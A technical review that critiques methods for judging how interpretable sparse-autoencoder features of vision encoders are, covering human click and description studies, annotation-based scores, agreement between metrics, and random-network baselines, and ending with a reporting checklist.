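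| Model | Localizability | Localizability, other heat maps | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

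ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it scored lowest on localizability and agreement. The differences in confidence were small, but they are a reason not to rely on an examiner's impression that a feature makes sense.

### Problems with the earlier test

In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine vision models with a forced-choice test. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it strongly. Colin and colleagues object that people can choose correctly by elimination. If the least activating images all show corn and one of the new images does too, the other is probably the answer, and participants can pick it without knowing what the unit responds to.

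One test replaced the images that strongly activate a unit with images from the middle of its activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer called ViT-B/32.

The 2023 study put ResNet-50 slightly ahead of the transformer, at 83% to 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, since ResNet-50 is then 23 points above its baseline and the transformer about 26. But subtraction is a rough correction, because someone who understands a unit doesn't need to eliminate anything. If participants understood a share u of the units and did as well as the baseline b on the rest, their score would be u + (1 − u)b. This gives u = 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for the transformer, so on that assumption the two models are about equal. The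 control therefore shows that the old ranking was unreliable, but not that the opposite ranking is right.

The click task removes the second image but may allow a different shortcut. Many people would probably click on the main object regardless of the examples, and these clicks would score well for any feature that is active on main objects. Repeating the task with uninformative examples would measure this effect, but Colin and colleagues do not report such a control.

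### How far the comparison can be trusted

The second set of heat maps weakens the result considerably. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. SigLIP and DINOv2 remain at the bottom, so the evidence that features are harder to locate is stronger for these two models than for foundation models in general. Changing the image-text model used to judge the descriptions matters less. Both supervised transformers still came first on plausibility with each of six alternatives.

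A plausible description can also be wrong. For example, "grass" would score well for one of DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features, because the crops would not show the animal that the feature depends on. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) argues that strongly activating images explain a feature well only when the feature is active in a limited area. A low score for DINOv2 may therefore be partly due to poor explanations of features that have a consistent meaning.

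The study probably favours the supervised models because it chose features by their importance for image classification, the task those models were trained to do. DINOv2 also has features for contours and depth, which matter less for classification and so were less likely to be chosen. Selecting the features most important for segmentation or depth estimation would show whether the ranking depends on the task.

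The researchers also examined only the last layer, where a supervised model is closest to its category decision. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* notes that most SAE studies of vision transformers focus on later layers. Repeating the human tests on several layers would be expensive, but an encoder's middle layers may be easier or harder to understand than its last.

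The SAEs also reconstructed different shares of the variation in each model's representation, about 72% for ViT-B, 80% for DINOv2 and 90% for SigLIP. The people's answers therefore cover less of what ViT-B represents, and the missing part could be harder to understand. Reconstruction alone doesn't explain the ranking, since ViT-S and ViT-B had almost the same reconstruction score but differed by 5.7 points on localizability.

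Colin and colleagues looked for model properties that correlate with interpretable features. Neither ImageNet accuracy nor segmentation performance correlated significantly with any of their measures of interpretability. The best predictor was locality, or how concentrated a feature's activation is. They measure it as H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂)/(√n − 1), where x is the heat map and n is its number of pixels. H is 0 when the activation is spread evenly and 1 when it is all on one pixel. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability.

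Each of these correlations compares only six models, so a lack of significance is weak evidence that accuracy and interpretability are unrelated. The correlations between segmentation and the three measures were all negative, from −0.54 to −0.77, so a trade-off is still possible. The paper also reports more than 30 correlations, and one or two would probably be significant by chance. Locality correlated with all three measures, which is harder to dismiss, but it comes from the same kind of heat map that participants saw and that was used to score their clicks.

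Even if the ranking is right, training without labels may not be what causes the difference. DINOv2 and DINOv3 both learned without labels, yet they differ by 8.6 points, more than DINOv3 and ViT-B do. Colin and colleagues suggest that DINOv3 does better because its training encourages local features. Training models of the same design on the same images with different targets would be a stronger test.

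### Comparing features with human annotations

Human studies are slow to repeat for every new SAE. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues use existing labels instead in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026). Their images come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of everyday object. They trained SAEs on the class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features.

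The first test looks for features that are active on the same images as a label. Suppose 100 bird photographs have the label "striped", and a feature is active on 80 photographs, 60 of them striped. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75 and its recall is 60/100 = 0.6, so its F1 score is 0.67. The method then looks for a second feature that is active on the striped photographs the first one missed. If that feature is active on 30 of them and on 10 more photographs without the label, the pair has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.9, and F1 rises to 0.82. By default the method stops at three features, or sooner if adding another doesn't help.

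This procedure counts a concept as present if any of the matched features is active. That works when an SAE has split a concept into cases, such as stripes on sparrows and stripes on finches, but not when a concept needs two features at once. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly" split between a feature for stripes and one for the belly. The procedure would then count a plain belly as a striped one.

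A feature may match a label only because it responds to something that often appears alongside the labelled object. All four top images for one feature matched to "sports ball" related to tennis, and one of them contained no visible ball. The second test therefore uses pairs of images that are meant to differ in one respect. The researchers used an image-editing program to change an attribute of a bird or remove an object from a scene. After checking the results, they kept 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scene images.

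The score for this test is Δ_add − Δ_rem, where each Δ is the average change in whether the matched features are active. For example, the program might change a bird's plain breast to a striped one. If the features for "striped" switch on in 50% of pairs and those for "plain" switch off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. The maximum is 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, where the program only removes objects.

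Klotz and colleagues checked their scores, and three older ones that other researchers use, on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. Both of their own scores clearly separated the trained SAEs from the rest, and the score for edited images fell almost to zero without training. One of the older scores, which measures whether similar images stay close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Another, which measures how alike a feature's images are, hardly changed.

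An untrained SAE still matched some labels, and matched them better as its dictionary grew, because more features produce more chance matches. Klotz and colleagues subtract this baseline. Even after this correction, larger dictionaries often matched labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. For one type of SAE trained on CLIP's representations of birds, label matching was best with 2,048 features, but the score for edited images peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, though the decline was milder for DINOv2 and one type of SAE kept improving.

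That advice may not apply to the dictionaries of 7,680 or more features that other researchers train on ImageNet. The bird collection is small, and some of the larger SAEs reconstructed new bird images less accurately, a sign of overfitting. The edits are also imperfect, and in a blind check reviewers rejected 10.7% of the bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed. Features matched to attributes that should have stayed the same changed 21% of the time for birds and 12% for scenes. The editing program may have caused some of these changes, but 21% is high for a test meant to change one attribute.

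Like Network Dissection, the test can only detect concepts that someone has annotated, so an examiner might mistake a feature that responds to a scanner's noise pattern for a meaningless one and discard it.

### Whether different scores agree

In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues investigated whether the usual ways of scoring vision SAEs agree with one another. They adapted a score from language models that tests whether an explanation predicts a feature's activity:

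1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe every square.
2. Show a language model the captions from five images that strongly activate a feature, together with the feature's activity in each square, and ask what the feature represents.
3. Give a language model this explanation and the captions of ten other images, five of which strongly activate the feature, and ask it to predict the activity in each square.
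4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

They applied this to 27 combinations of three types of SAE, three encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised transformer) and three image collections. One of the SAE types, matching pursuit, chooses features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones did not. In the table, coherence measures how much the features' directions overlap.

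| SAE | Share of features active | Reconstruction (R²) | Coherence | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.21–0.31 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.84–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 |

All 27 SAEs reconstructed the representations well, but none reached a prediction score of 0.5. The prediction score did not correlate strongly with any other measure, including one designed to test whether each feature has a single meaning. An SAE's reconstruction accuracy is therefore little evidence of whether people can understand its features.

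*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* tests the hypothesis less directly than its title suggests. The hypothesis predicts sparse features with nearly independent directions, but the sparser SAEs in the experiments had directions that overlapped more. This counts against using sparsity and low overlap together as signs of a good dictionary. It doesn't show that the encoders represent concepts non-linearly, because the overlap may come from the SAEs. One could test the hypothesis directly by changing one known property, such as an object's size, in equal steps and checking whether the representation moves the same distance in the same direction each time.

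The settings also limit the conclusions. An SAE with half its features active is hardly sparse, and even 20% is 40 times the share in the DINOv2 and DINOv3 dictionaries that Colin and colleagues used. The standard SAEs also have the same coherence, 0.2111, for both SigLIP and the supervised transformer on all three image collections. Training on different encoders and images should produce different dictionaries, so the identical values suggest that the directions stayed very close to the same random starting point. If so, nearly random directions had prediction scores of up to 0.35.

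The language model also bases its predictions on captions, which lose visual detail. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, so they do carry relevant information. A survey found a correlation of 0.62 between the language model's scores and people's, but it covered only two features and 14 usable images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

### Features from untrained networks

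Research on language models revealed a more basic problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same with copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers, keeping the average and spread of each set of weights. Another language model then explained the features and had to use the explanations to recognise correctly marked examples.

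In the largest model, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained network. The gap was wider in small models. When the researchers fed the trained network random noise in place of each word, the scores fell almost to chance, so the scores seem to depend largely on patterns in the text. If a word always enters the network as the same list of numbers, a random network can preserve enough of that list for an SAE to find a feature for the word.

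In the trained network, however, features depended less and less on single words in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. Features in the random copies continued to depend on one or a few words. An average interpretability score does not reflect this difference, because a feature for the word "river" is just as easy to explain as a feature for a more abstract idea.

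The same problem probably arises with images. Heap and colleagues point out that in the 1990s Olshausen and Field explained the responses of cells in the visual cortex as a sparse code for natural images. An SAE trained on an untrained vision transformer could plausibly find features for blue patches or vertical edges. People would easily name these features even though the encoder had learned nothing.

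No published study seems to have trained SAEs on an untrained vision encoder and scored the features. An examiner could do this by giving a copy of DINOv3 random parameters with the same average and spread in each layer as the original, training an SAE on it and repeating the click and description tasks. If the scores were similar, the original results would be weak evidence of what DINOv3 had learned. Another useful check is whether a feature responds to an object from several angles and under different lighting, since a feature for a simple colour or texture should fail that test.

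The closest existing work randomises the SAE but keeps the trained encoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained and randomly initialised SAEs on four layers of CLIP by looking at the images that activated their features. Some trained features were clearer in two of the layers, but in the other two many were ambiguous. They did not score the images, so this is only a rough indication. The tests by Klotz and colleagues are better evidence that training a vision SAE adds something, but those tests also used trained encoders.

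Korznikov and colleagues ran their main experiments on language models, holding parts of an SAE at or near their random starting values and training the rest. The table gives results for one layer of Gemma 2, a Google language model. Probing measures how well one SAE feature identifies a concept (0.50 is chance), and editing measures whether changing features alters one fact without affecting others.

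| SAE | Reconstruction | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

When the directions stayed close to random ones, the features were also almost as easy to explain, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. However, "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which is a looser limit than it sounds. If a random unit vector r and a true feature f, also of unit length, are at right angles, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f meets the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with f, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in this model. The SAEs with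 completely fixed directions are the stricter baseline, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing, though not much worse on probing.

They also created artificial data from 3,200 known features to count how many an SAE recovered. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE all reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An SAE could therefore miss a rare false cue as well as a faint one, even if its reconstruction score is good.

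### What a credible claim should report

Anyone who claims to have explained part of a vision model should report:

1. The encoder, layer and type of token, and the SAE's size, sparsity and training images.
2. How many features the examiner looked at and how they were selected. A random sample should accompany any hand-picked examples.
3. How much of the representation the SAE reconstructs, and how the application's accuracy changes when the reconstruction replaces the original.
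4. How well the explanation predicts the feature's activity on new images, including near misses such as terriers for a "spaniel" feature.
5. How people or language models score on the same test when the examples are uninformative.
6. The scores of an untrained SAE, and of an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the encoder.
7. Whether the feature reappears when the SAE starts from different random weights, and whether the result holds with another scoring method.
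8. Whether heat maps change when the encoder's parameters are random, and which real photographs support any synthetic picture.
9. The effect of switching the feature off or strengthening it, compared with the same change to other features that are equally active.
10. How much of the application's output depends on features without a reliable name.
11. The number of models, people and images behind each result, the margin of error, and how many comparisons the researchers tried.
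12. The kinds of image on which the examiner tested the explanation, since a feature that someone has tested only on ImageNet photographs may behave differently on X-rays.
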